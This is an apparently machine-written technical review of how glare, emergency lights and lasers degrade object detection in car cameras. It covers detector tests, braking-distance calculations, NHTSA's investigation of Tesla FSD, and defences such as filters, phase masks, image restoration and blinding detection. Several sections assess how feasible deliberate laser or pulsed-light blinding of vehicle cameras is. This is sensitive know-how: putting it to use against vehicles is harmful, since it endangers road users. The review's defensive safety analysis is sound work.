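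Darkness made the effect stronger. The researchers filmed a car from 5 metres away with a phone as daylight faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would still be detected at 0.59, although the lights had made it go undetected in another test.

Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10 metres from the car and lower at both shorter and longer distances. According to the paper, the lights saturate more of the image at close range, while at long range their glare covers a car that is already small. The car filled 42% of the frame at 5 metres but only 0.9% at 30 metres.

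The results for camera settings are harder to explain. Longer exposure times made the scores less stable, as expected if saturation were the cause. But higher ISO settings made them more stable, even though they increase gain, which also pushes pixels towards their maximum. The paper does not specify whether the phone held its other settings fixed. If it automatically shortened the exposure when the ISO went up, both tests may have measured the benefit of a short exposure.

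Saturation may not be the main cause of the low scores. *PaniCar* attributes them to a change in the car's tonal distribution, the histogram of its brightness values, and supports this with the two frames from the Tesla. The histograms differ, but they would differ whether the lights had hidden part of the car, tinted it or washed it out, so the difference doesn't identify the cause. Retraining the detectors on images with artificial emergency lights raised the scores of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which suggests that much of the information was still in the images but unfamiliar to the detectors.

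Driving software often follows objects from frame to frame with a tracker, which can keep estimating an object's position for a few frames after the detector misses it. The researchers added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN and found that the confidence scores fluctuated as before. They conclude that tracking does not solve the problem, but a graph of scores does not show whether the trackers kept following objects that the detector missed.

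### Real glare and a current detector

In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) measured object detection in real windscreen glare. They used about 100,000 pairs of driving images. Each pair had one image from an ordinary camera and one from a short-wave infrared (SWIR) camera, which detects light with longer wavelengths than people can see. They tested RF-DETR, a recent detector, after further training it on driving images from the same collection.

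In the glare images, the detector found 33% of the labelled objects with the ordinary camera and 72% with the infrared one. About 85% of its detections with the ordinary camera were correct. For every 1,000 labelled objects, this works out to 332 found, 668 missed and about 57 false detections. Glare on the windscreen therefore mostly hid objects, unlike the laser in Munich, which hid one object and added another.

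These figures do not describe average glare, because the researchers chose scenes where infrared helps. They used other detectors to find image pairs in which only the infrared image yielded extra objects, then checked the pairs by hand and kept 532, including the glare images. They also labelled every object visible in either image, so some of the missed objects may have been completely saturated in the ordinary image, where a person could not have found them either.

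For comparison, the same detector found 76% of objects in a general set of 800 ordinary images. Those images have a different mix of scenes and objects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that extra training on driving images did not make the detector reliable in severe glare.

In a sequence of about 200 frames from a drive through a tunnel, Mehra and colleagues counted how often their detectors found two vehicles ahead. At the entrance, the ordinary camera did slightly better than the infrared one because its colours helped pick out a vehicle in a dark area. Near the exit, glare saturated the ordinary camera's image and its detections dropped sharply, while the infrared results stayed fairly stable. Once the car was outside, the two cameras did equally well again.

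### When part of the image is still clear

Blinding light often overexposes only part of an image. The rest may help a detector find an object by showing part of it, such as a car's wheels below the glare, or surroundings in which the object is likely. Relying on surroundings is risky, because a detector that reports a sign wherever one is likely will also report signs that are not there.

Saturating only part of an image can cause an error. Stein and Stern used a pulsed light to put a few saturated stripes across a webcam's view of a coffee mug. ResNet50, a network that assigns one label to a whole image, gave the wrong label in 85% of 254 trials, even though parts of the mug were visible between the stripes. The researchers designed the stripes to fool this network and ran the test in the dark, so accidental glare of the same size would probably cause fewer errors.

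Researchers cannot tell from image measurements alone whether context helped a detector find an object it would otherwise have missed. In the comma 3X test by Domeke and colleagues, the pulsed light raised the pedestrian's contrast with the background, but it also caused glare and a dark band that made nearby road harder to see. The contrast measurement is not enough to determine whether the pedestrian became easier or harder to detect.

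Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, directly tested whether the position of glare matters for end-to-end driving models, which plan the car's path from camera images without a separate object detector. They added artificial glare to recorded scenes with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the car's path, placing it either over this hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. They counted a collision when the model's planned path overlapped with the hazard's recorded position at the same moment.

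These are the results for a model called AutoVLA in 688 scenes:

| Glare | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Moderate, away from the hazard | 15.7% |
| Moderate, over the hazard | 19.9% |
| Strong, over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Strong, over the hazard, in the latest frame only | 16.6% |

Glare raised AutoVLA's collision rate only when it hid the hazard. The artificial glare also includes a faint veil over the whole image, which at the moderate setting lowers contrast everywhere by about a fifth. This veil did not raise the collision rate when the glare was away from the hazard, so the model seems to have worked despite a modest loss of contrast.

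AutoVLA receives four frames that cover the last 1.5 seconds. When strong glare affected only the newest frame, the earlier frames compensated for the hidden hazard, and the collision rate was not significantly different from the rate without glare. A detector that works on single frames cannot use earlier frames in this way.

The researchers left the images from AutoVLA's front-left and front-right cameras clear, but this did not solve the problem. A hazard straight ahead is probably visible mainly in the front camera, so the other two could not replace what the glare had hidden.

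By contrast, when strong glare covered the hazard, another model, Qwen-Drive, planned to drive about 0.6 metres less over five seconds, and its collision rate did not rise significantly. But moderate glare away from the hazard raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points, a significant increase. This contradicts the statement in the paper's summary that glare away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged.

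Qwen-Drive also lost its resistance to glare in a second set of about 600 scenes, which included night and rain. Strong glare over the hazard raised its collision rate from 5.2% to 11.5% and AutoVLA's from 19.8% to 25.3%.

Guo and Song also compared glare with fog. They point out that a saturated area holds no trace of the hazard, while fog leaves a weak trace of every object. Yet in the first set of scenes, fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points, the largest increase for any model under any condition. A model can therefore fail even when the image still contains information about the hazard. The effect of fog was not significant in the second set, so it may depend heavily on the scenes.

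These percentages do not predict real crash rates. AutoVLA had a collision rate of 16.1% even without glare, in scenes where the human drivers had no collisions by the same measure. The glare was also added to finished images, so auto-exposure and HDR could not adjust to it.

### Detection with a permanently damaged sensor

Nobody seems to have measured how well object detectors work with a laser-damaged sensor. The closest evidence comes from *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which added simulated camera faults to driving images and ran several detectors on them. Dead pixels had limited effects, and the detectors tolerated bands across the image well.

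Scattered dead pixels are a mild fault. Many sensors or image processors fill in known defects from neighbouring pixels, and an object that covers thousands of pixels loses little if a few are missing. But a laser can damage a solid cluster of pixels, which leaves fewer working neighbours to fill in from.

A damaged spot covers more of an object that appears small in the image. Suppose a camera has 2,880 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. A pedestrian half a metre wide is about 12 pixels wide at 100 metres and 125 at 10 metres. A spot 15 pixels across could cover the full width of the distant pedestrian but only a small part of the nearby one. The spot stays in the same place in the image, so it would usually hide a moving object for only a few frames, but it could hide something straight ahead for much longer because that object may barely move in the image.

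The effects of damage can also spread beyond the broken pixels. When a camera reconstructs colours from its filter mosaic, it mixes faulty values into neighbouring pixels, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a paper on simulating camera faults.

The same paper describes hot pixels, which produce a signal without light. In its examples, radiation causes them, and they get brighter with longer exposures and higher gain. If the white pixels left by laser pulses behave the same way, the damage would be most visible at night, when a camera needs long exposures and detectors already have less contrast to work with.

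## When a blinded camera leads to a driving error

A missed detection causes a driving error only if nothing else in the car makes up for it. When the camera loses a vehicle ahead, the software may still have its last position stored, another sensor may pick it up, the car may slow down because its camera is blinded, or the driver may brake.

### From a missed detection to a crash

Tracking is usually the first safeguard against missed detections. *PaniCar* explains that in some driver-assistance systems, the planning software decides how to drive from the paths that a tracker computes. A tracker that keeps an object for ten frames after the last detection can cover a gap of a third of a second at 30 frames per second. Its position estimate becomes less accurate the longer it keeps the object. For example, a tracker that assumes constant speed would misplace a hard-braking vehicle by about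 3.5 metres after one second. Trackers also cannot follow an object that the light hid from the start.

A second camera helps if it can see the same object and is out of the light's reach. Cameras that share a housing behind the windscreen are centimetres apart and face the same way, so a broad beam or low sun can blind them together. Cameras on the sides of the car may escape the light, but they did not make up for the front camera in Guo and Song's glare tests.

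Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or light, so glare in a camera does not affect them. They can detect a stopped lorry but not the colour of a traffic light.

If the software detects that a camera is blinded, it can slow the car, stop it, continue with the other sensors or hand control to the driver. Each response has risks. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash, and a handover only works if the driver is paying attention.

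These safeguards are less independent than they look, because low sun shines into the driver's eyes as well as the camera. If the camera and the driver each missed a hazard one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both would miss it one time in a hundred. When low sun affects both, they are likely to fail together much more often than that.

The danger of a missed detection also depends on which object the car misses. Missing one car in its lane can be more dangerous than missing ten parked beside the road. Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked two detectors that estimate the position of objects in three dimensions, and measured both their precision and the safety of the resulting driving. The thesis describes the two effects as "decoupled", so a large drop in precision did not reliably indicate more dangerous driving. The attacks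 used misleading patterns, not blinding, but the same caution applies to the detection scores in the previous section.

### Converting seconds into metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle that its camera could normally detect from 120 metres away. The camera goes blind at exactly that point, and no other sensor helps. Once the image returns, the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. The distance the car needs is

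distance = speed × (blind time + reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

| Blind time | Distance travelled blind | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 69 m | Stops 51 m short |
| 1 s | 28 m | 97 m | Stops 23 m short |
| 2 s | 56 m | 125 m | Hits the vehicle at 29 km/h |
| 3 s | 83 m | 152 m | Hits the vehicle at 77 km/h |

One second of blindness uses up only spare distance. Two seconds lead to a fairly slow collision, and three to a very serious one. At 50 km/h, the same car could be blind for about seven seconds and still stop in time.

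How the car responds while its camera is blinded can matter as much as how long the blinding lasts. If the car in the example slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment the camera is blinded, the blinding can last two seconds and the car will still stop about 20 metres short of the vehicle. If it instead keeps its speed for one second and then hands over to a driver who needs two seconds to start braking, it hits the vehicle at about 58 km/h.

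### The QCar experiment

Few researchers have blinded a camera on a vehicle that was driving itself. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* describes one such test on the QCar, a research vehicle about a tenth the size of a car. The QCar has four ordinary cameras, a depth camera (which measures the distance to each point in view), a lidar and a motion sensor. The researchers shone a wide-beam laser into the depth camera while the QCar drove itself, to try to degrade its obstacle detection and braking.

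The laser's controller recorded when the beam was on and off. The researchers started this record and the QCar's driving record at the same moment and sampled both at the same rate, so they could label each driving sample as normal or attacked. They collected 88,976 samples, 43,975 of them from attacks, and used the data to train software to recognise blinding.

The paper does not report whether the laser affected obstacle detection or braking. It does not report missed obstacles, collisions, or stopping distances with and without the laser. The software could usually distinguish attacked samples from normal ones, which suggests that the laser changed the recorded data, but this change need not have affected the driving.

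The paper's graph of the QCar stopping correctly at a stop sign after an attack comes from a separate experiment, not the blinding test. The researchers tampered with the vehicle's detection software instead of using the laser, and a backup took over.

Even with braking measurements, a model vehicle could show whether the software detects a blinded sensor and what command it then sends to the brakes, but it would be much less useful for judging how dangerous the delay would be. In the stop sign run, the QCar drove at about 0.33 metres per second, which the paper compares to about 12 km/h in a full-size vehicle. The tenfold difference in speed matches the difference in size, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. At the braking rate used above, the QCar would stop within 8 millimetres and the road car within 80 centimetres, a hundred times as far. A delay that hardly matters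 for the model could therefore cause a crash at road speeds.

The beam is also easier to keep on a slow model vehicle than on a car in traffic. A depth camera can also fail differently from an ordinary driving camera, because its software needs distances as well as a recognisable image.

### Why the Munich survey gives blinding a risk of 4 out of 5

ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Engineers using it rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. In their survey, Kühr and colleagues applied the standard to published attacks on cameras, including the 2015 blinding attack by Petit and colleagues.

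The standard recommends assessing impact by safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. Kühr and colleagues used only safety and operational damage, and added their own criterion of whether the attacker can choose the result. Blinding scores lower on that criterion. They rated the impact of the 2015 attack as major, or 3 out of 4. In their scheme, "major" means severe injuries or the loss of an important vehicle function, while "severe" means life-threatening or fatal injuries or the loss of a core function.

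Feasibility is a sum of penalty points, where fewer points mean an easier attack:

| Factor | 2015 attack | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Minimal | 0 to 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | None needed | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Tested within 10 metres | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | 9 |

A total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, which is worth 4 out of 4. The 2015 attack has at most 4 points, so it is well inside this range. The risk is then

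risk = 5 × (impact × feasibility) ÷ 16

rounded to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of 1. For the 2015 attack, this gives 5 × 12 ÷ 16 = 3.75, which rounds to 4. (The formula printed in the survey rounds before multiplying by five, which would give 5. The survey's own risk table has 4, so the printed version is probably a slip.)

Two choices by Kühr and colleagues may make the attack look easier than it would under a stricter reading of the standard. They replaced the window of opportunity, which is meant to describe the access an attacker needs, with the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack. That distance is weak evidence of whether someone could hit a camera on a moving car. They also left out the time needed to prepare an attack, because they thought it made little sense for attacks that exploit hardware. Each factor can only add points, and more points mean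 lower feasibility, so including preparation time could have lowered the feasibility but not raised it.

The first choice has little effect on the result, however. Even if the window of opportunity had the maximum of 10 points, the total would be at most 13 and the risk would still be 4. The risk would fall to 3 only if the attack also needed, for example, specialised equipment.

The impact rating is harder to defend. No car was moving in the 2015 tests, and the only effect on a product was a blank display, so "major" describes what could happen on a road. If the impact were rated moderate, the risk score would be 3. The survey gives that score to an older system that used light to stop people from filming in a room, which it rates as equally feasible but less harmful.

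The survey gave thirteen attacks a score of 4 or 5, including blinding, which scored 4, and an infrared attack on self-driving cars, which scored 5. Blinding's score is a reason to take it seriously when designing a car, but it is not an estimate of how often blinding will happen or how often it would cause a crash.

### Could someone blind a moving car?

One objection to the laboratory evidence is that the test distances were very short. Petit and colleagues tested the camera from at most 2 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.14 seconds. At that speed, a car covers even the 10 metres in the Munich stop sign test in only 0.7 seconds. In the braking example, a car at 50 km/h could be blind for ten times as long and still stop. If light could blind a camera only from such distances, it would rarely cause a crash with something the car could have seen much earlier.

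But researchers chose these distances to suit their laboratories and did not look for where the effect ends. A laser beam also loses intensity slowly at first, so blinding from farther away is plausible in principle. However, none of these tests measured how well blinding works on a production car camera at the distances that matter for braking.

A moving car adds a second difficulty, because a narrow beam has to stay on a lens a few millimetres wide. If a car at 50 km/h drives across a fixed beam 5 centimetres wide, the lens is in the light for less than 4 milliseconds, about a ninth of a frame at 30 frames per second. Road bumps and the windscreen add to the difficulty. A wider beam is easier to keep on the lens but spreads the same power over a larger area, so less light enters the lens.

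Unaimed lights, not just precisely aimed lasers, can disrupt object detection. The roof lights in *PaniCar* shine in many directions, yet they made detection scores unstable. *PaniCar* notes that someone could use such lights on purpose, but it did not test this on a moving car, so it does not show that a deliberate attack would work in traffic.

A driver is likely to notice a visible beam strong enough to white out an image, and software can easily detect a sudden change in the whole image. This would make it hard to blind cars repeatedly without getting caught, but it would not prevent the first failure unless the car responded in time. A driver who notices a bright light may also not realise that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, and people cannot see near-infrared light at all.

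Blinding a parked camera in a laboratory is easy, but causing a crash this way would require the right light, position and speed to coincide with failed safeguards. No experiment described so far has produced that combination.

### Crashes with parked emergency vehicles

Neither the Munich survey nor *PaniCar* documents a confirmed case of someone deliberately blinding a car's camera on a public road. The evidence about consequences comes from accidents, which show what can happen when a driving system fails to respond to something in its path, but not how easily an attacker could cause such a failure.

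*PaniCar* counts 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked fire engines, police cars or ambulances. Some of the crashes injured or killed people. In a typical case, according to the paper, a distracted driver approaches in the dark with Autopilot on while the parked vehicle's lights are flashing.

According to the paper, distraction is a main cause of these crashes, so at least one safeguard other than object detection failed. The detector tests make it plausible that the flashing lights contributed, but the researchers could not test Tesla's own detectors. To find out how much the lights mattered, investigators would need to know how often the same cars hit parked vehicles without flashing lights in similar conditions.

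The researchers sent their findings to the manufacturers and to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This confirms that the problem occurs on real roads, but not what causes it. Tesla thanked the researchers and said that its reward programme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. However, flashing lights are a normal part of traffic, so a car has to handle them whether or not someone is attacking it.

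### The US investigation of Tesla in glare and fog

The closest real-world parallel to a blinded camera comes from NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar and introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor. FSD now relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead.

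NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A tracker cannot make up for blindness that lasts too long or starts before the vehicle is detected. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA was examining six additional crashes.

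Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. It apparently would not have fixed the problem in the other six.

The company has also said that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates vision loss from glare. If this means using raw sensor data before image processing, it could help with washed-out images but not with saturated pixels.

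These crashes are evidence that several safeguards can fail at once on a public road when camera visibility is poor. They are weaker evidence about overexposure, because the investigation covers glare, fog and airborne dust together, and NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes involved glare. They also do not give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that data limitations kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

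In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can pursue a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It focuses on whether FSD can detect that its vision is degraded and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA followed up in July with a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

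Other questions concern the delays that affect whether a driver can still brake in time. Tesla has to state how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. Tesla also has to describe any braking or steering by the car during the handover. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay.

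NHTSA also asked for the distance driven with FSD each month, which would help relate the number of crashes to the distance driven. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. News coverage up to early December reported neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

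## Defences and what each one leaves exposed

The Tesla investigation concerns cars that did not detect in time that their cameras had stopped producing usable images. Besides this late defence, engineers can keep some of the light off the sensor, choose a better exposure, repair the image or retrain the object detector. Defences that act earlier can save more information but interfere more with ordinary images. Petit and colleagues point out that most camera defences require hardware changes, so designers have to weigh protection against sensitivity, image quality, size and price.

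### Filters and light-darkening materials

An infrared-cut filter can protect a camera from near-infrared light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* notes that CMOS sensors have very similar sensitivity between 800 and 1,000 nanometres, so switching to a different sensor would probably not give the same protection.

For cameras that need near-infrared light at night, Petit and colleagues suggested a removable filter, which an electromagnet inserts by day and removes at night. This leaves the camera exposed at night, when the least light is needed to blind it. The camera could also insert the filter when its auto-exposure reaches its limit, but by then the light is already hiding part of the scene. An attacker could also trigger the filter repeatedly, which the researchers warn could damage the camera.

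Infrared filters do not protect against visible light. A camera that can detect a red traffic light also lets in red laser light. A filter could block one narrow band of colour, but a laser of another colour would still get through.

Petit and colleagues also proposed materials that darken in strong light, like the lenses of some sunglasses, but leave dim scenes unchanged. Their example, vanadium-doped zinc telluride, filters light from 630 to 1,300 nanometres, which includes red and near-infrared light but not green or blue. The researchers did not test any of these materials.

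A material that darkens at the front of the lens dims the whole scene along with the laser, because light from every part of the scene passes through it. Glare that was 1,000 times as bright as the pedestrian behind it is still 1,000 times as bright. The dimming can prevent damage and give auto-exposure more room to adjust, but it does not make the pedestrian visible again. A material placed where the lens forms an image could darken only at the laser's spot, but it would have to withstand the focused beam.

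Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Shield*, propose a polariser, a filter that passes light waves vibrating in one direction. Many lasers emit light that vibrates in a single direction, while most light from a scene is a mixture. For polarised light, an ideal filter follows

transmitted light = incoming light × cos²(angle)

where the angle is between the light's direction of vibration and the filter's. At 90 degrees, the filter blocks the laser completely. At 80 degrees, 3% gets through, so a laser a million times too bright for the sensor would still be 30,000 times too bright. A fixed polariser therefore works well only if the laser happens to have the right orientation. It also removes about half the light from the scene, which is a real cost at night.

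*Learning to See Through Dazzle* lists several other optical defences, including liquid crystals and polymer coatings. It concludes that none of them covers a wide enough range of colours while also providing a fast response, stability and good image quality.

### What HDR and better exposure control can add

HDR imaging made the stop sign in the Munich test detectable again, but it only raises the light level at which the sensor saturates. An extra 40 dB at the bright end raises that level a hundredfold, and a strong laser can still exceed it.

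Glare can hide an object in noise even without saturating the sensor. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from frame to frame. Suppose a pedestrian produces 400 electrons per pixel and the road 600, and glare adds a million. A split-pixel sensor would switch to its small detector, which is 100 times less sensitive. That detector collects about 10,000 electrons from the glare, with random variation of about 100, while the pedestrian and the road differ by only 2. To reduce the noise to the size of this difference, the software would have to average about 2,500 pixels, more than a distant pedestrian covers.

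HDR also introduces a weakness when the camera takes exposures one after another and merges them. Domeke and colleagues exploited this with pulsed light. Split-pixel sensors are less vulnerable to it.

Exposure control can be improved without new optics. A controller could choose the exposure that keeps the most detail in the areas that matter for driving, or learn from a detector's results which exposures work best, instead of aiming for an average brightness. In the earlier dusk example, a light covering 30% of the image made the control loop cut the exposure to 33 microseconds, which left the pedestrian and the road only 3 levels apart in brightness. Keeping the 1-millisecond exposure would have left the bright area white but kept the pedestrian and the road 100 levels apart, provided that flare did not reach them.

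Setting the exposure for selected areas outside the bright one means losing anything inside the bright area. The controller must also choose which areas matter before the detector has found anything there. If it adjusts the exposure to suit objects already detected, it may keep a visible car well exposed while a pedestrian stays hidden in the shadows.

A camera can cycle through several exposures instead of using just one, as Gamache and colleagues did at the tunnel exit. With three exposures at 30 frames per second, however, it takes only ten images per second at each. No exposure setting can separate an object from glare that falls on the same pixels.

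### Spreading the laser before restoring the image

*Learning to See Through Dazzle* combines a phase mask with a neural network. The mask is a transparent plate next to the lens that delays different parts of the incoming light by different amounts, so the lens spreads a laser over many hundreds of pixels instead of focusing it onto a few. The mask lowers the laser's peak irradiance about a thousandfold while letting through nearly all the light from the scene.

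The mask spreads the light from every other point in the same way, so it blurs the whole image. But a known blur can often be reversed. Suppose three neighbouring points have brightnesses of 10, 50 and 20, and a very simple mask sends half of each point's light to its own pixel and half to the next pixel on the right. The camera records 5, 30 and 35. Software that knows the rule can work out the original values:

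- first point: 2 × 5 = 10
- second point: 2 × 30 − 10 = 50
- third point: 2 × 35 − 50 = 20

Noise makes the calculation less accurate. If the first pixel reads 6 instead of 5, the results are 12, 48 and 22. If the second pixel is saturated, the calculation stops there. Real masks spread light much more widely, so their designers look for patterns that keep enough contrast in both coarse and fine detail.

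With the mask's thousandfold reduction, a laser up to about 1,000 times the saturation level no longer saturates any pixels by itself. At a million times the saturation level, where damage may begin according to the paper, the reduced peak is still 1,000 times above saturation. The mask then helps protect the sensor, but the laser still leaves a white patch in the image.

The restoration network first fills in the saturated patch and removes noise, then reverses the blur, and finally refines the details. The first and last steps use generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

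The researchers trained the network on 10,000 images with simulated lasers. They then compared three versions of it with 11 other methods on 7,000 simulated test images. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ mean squared error)

Here pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a higher PSNR means a smaller error. The most elaborate version, SGAN-F, had the highest PSNR in the simulation, 27.67 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the brightness range.

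In the laboratory, SGAN-F scored 22.13 dB, an error of about 8%, and 12 of the other 13 methods did better. The simplest version, SGAN-B, scored highest, at 26.03 dB. According to the paper, reflections inside the lens may have caused the change, because the simulation had left them out. This matters for cars because flare is one of the main ways light hides a scene.

The laboratory test used a single scene in red light, photographed once with the laser and once without. The laser's intensity was about 10,000 times the saturation level, a hundredth of the highest level in the simulations. The exposure time was a tenth of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The network restored 25 images per second, each only 256 by 256 pixels. The automotive camera described in the first section produces images with about 80 times as many pixels.

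In *Learning to See Through Flare*, Peng and colleagues address two of these gaps. A phase mask affects each colour differently, so they designed theirs for the whole visible spectrum. They also simulated flare from dirt, scratches and grease on the lens. They trained the mask and the restoration network together on 100,000 images, rather than designing the mask first. The training favoured masks that weakened the laser and let light from the scene through.

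Measured by the error in pixel values, the restored images were on average 10.1% better than with the older mask. How much more the new mask weakens a laser is less clear, because the factor is 5 in the paper's text and 100 in a figure caption. If the older mask reduces the peak a thousandfold, a laser at a million times the saturation level would still be 200 times too bright with a factor of 5, and 10 times too bright with a factor of 100. All of these results come from simulations, and the earlier network's ranking changed sharply when the researchers tested it in a laboratory.

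### Is a restored image safe to drive on?

A restored image can score well despite a fatal mistake. Suppose a network restores an image of 2,880 by 1,860 pixels perfectly, except that it replaces a distant pedestrian with empty road. If the pedestrian covered about 500 pixels and each is now wrong by 20% of the brightness range, the image's PSNR is about 54 dB, far better than any result in either paper.

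This kind of mistake is plausible because empty road is usually a good guess for what a white patch on a road hides, and training rewards good guesses. If the pedestrian left no trace in the image, nothing in the network's input distinguishes this case from an empty road. The restored image may be more dangerous than the blinded one, because a white patch at least shows that information is missing.

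Neither restoration paper measures object detection. *PaniCar* tests it on videos of emergency vehicles after applying four existing flare-removal methods. Faster R-CNN's average confidence score fell from 0.63 to between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the method, and YOLOv3's went from 0.50 to between 0.30 and 0.51. These methods improve standard measures of image quality, so a better-looking image does not always help a detector.

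*REVIVE* (2026), which restores images from cameras with dirty or covered lenses, sensibly treats a restored image as a candidate for the detector to examine, not as a command to the car. When confidence in the restoration is low, the car should rely on other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop safely. For a dazzled camera, the software could also mark the pixels it filled in, so that the planner treats that part of the road as unknown instead of empty.

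### Caracetamol and retrained detectors

*PaniCar* proposes Caracetamol as a defence against the effects of emergency lights. The original detector runs on each unchanged frame, while a second network removes flare from a copy and passes that copy to a retrained version of the detector. Caracetamol combines both sets of detections, so it keeps everything the original detector found.

There were too few night-time images of emergency lights to retrain the detectors, so the researchers added artificial red or blue flashes to about 27,500 night images from a public driving dataset. They placed the flashes at random, not just on vehicle roofs, because someone might put lights elsewhere.

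The researchers tested the flare remover and the retrained detectors separately and together on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles:

| Detector | Version | Average score | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Original | 0.50 | 51% | 24% |
| YOLOv3 | Flare removal only | 0.48 | 46% | 17% |
| YOLOv3 | Retraining only | 0.54 | 89% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | Both | 0.71 | 100% | 7% |
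| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | Flare removal only | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retraining only | 0.80 | 91% | 62% |
| Faster R-CNN | Both | 0.81 | 95% | 61% |
| SSD | Original | 0.49 | 47% | 23% |
| SSD | Flare removal only | 0.46 | 39% | 16% |
| SSD | Retraining only | 0.40 | 27% | 11% |
| SSD | Both | 0.56 | 56% | 21% |

Removing flare alone did not help any of the detectors. Retraining accounts for almost all of Faster R-CNN's improvement. YOLOv3 improved a lot only with both flare removal and retraining, and the benefit depended on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it went from losing about half its detections to losing none, but at 0.8 it kept 7%, down from 24%. SSD got worse with retraining alone and improved only modestly with both.

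These figures cover only confidence scores for vehicles that were really there, not how many false objects Caracetamol adds. Keeping every detection from two detectors could easily add some. The flare remover was also trained on about 1,000 images from the same YouTube collection, so it may perform worse on different footage.

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, flare removal and the retrained detector together took 26 milliseconds per frame with YOLOv3 (38 frames per second) and 37 milliseconds with Faster R-CNN (27 frames per second). But these times seem to leave out the original detector, which Caracetamol also needs. If one processor ran everything in turn, the totals would be about 47 milliseconds (21 frames per second) and 69 milliseconds (14 frames per second). To reach the faster rates, a car would need enough computing power to run both detectors at once.

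The researchers built Caracetamol for flashing lights that leave part of the vehicle visible, and they did not test it on deliberate blinding.

### Recognising a blinded camera

If the image cannot be recovered, the car should at least detect that it is unreliable. *Autonomous Vehicles Camera Blinding Attack Detection Using Sequence Modelling and Predictive Analytics* (D H and Ansari, 2020) describes an early method in which a neural network predicts the next video frame from the previous ones. The software compares the prediction with the frame that arrives and reports blinding if the two are not similar enough.

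An alarm that compares each camera frame with a network's prediction should work best when a light first comes on. If the light stays on, the network starts predicting from white frames and may correctly predict another one, which would stop the alarm while the camera is still blind. A car leaving a tunnel can cause a false alarm, because the image changes suddenly without an attack. Software could reduce both errors by keeping a record of past alarms and checking how many pixels are saturated.

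*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* reports detection rates from the laser test on the small QCar research vehicle. The researchers trained seven types of classifier to label each sample of driving data as normal or attacked. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It labelled 83.8% of samples correctly and caught 89.4% of the attacked ones, and 80.1% of its alarms were correct. The numbers of normal and attacked samples imply that it raised false alarms on about 22% of the normal ones.

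The same paper also reports a much better result from a test of different alarm thresholds, in which the random forest missed none of 13,902 attacked samples and raised false alarms on 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 4%. This is hard to reconcile with the first result. Attacks made up 78% of the samples in this test but 49% of the full dataset, so the researchers must have divided the data differently. The first result is probably the better guide because it is an average over five test sets with the same proportion of attacks as the full dataset.

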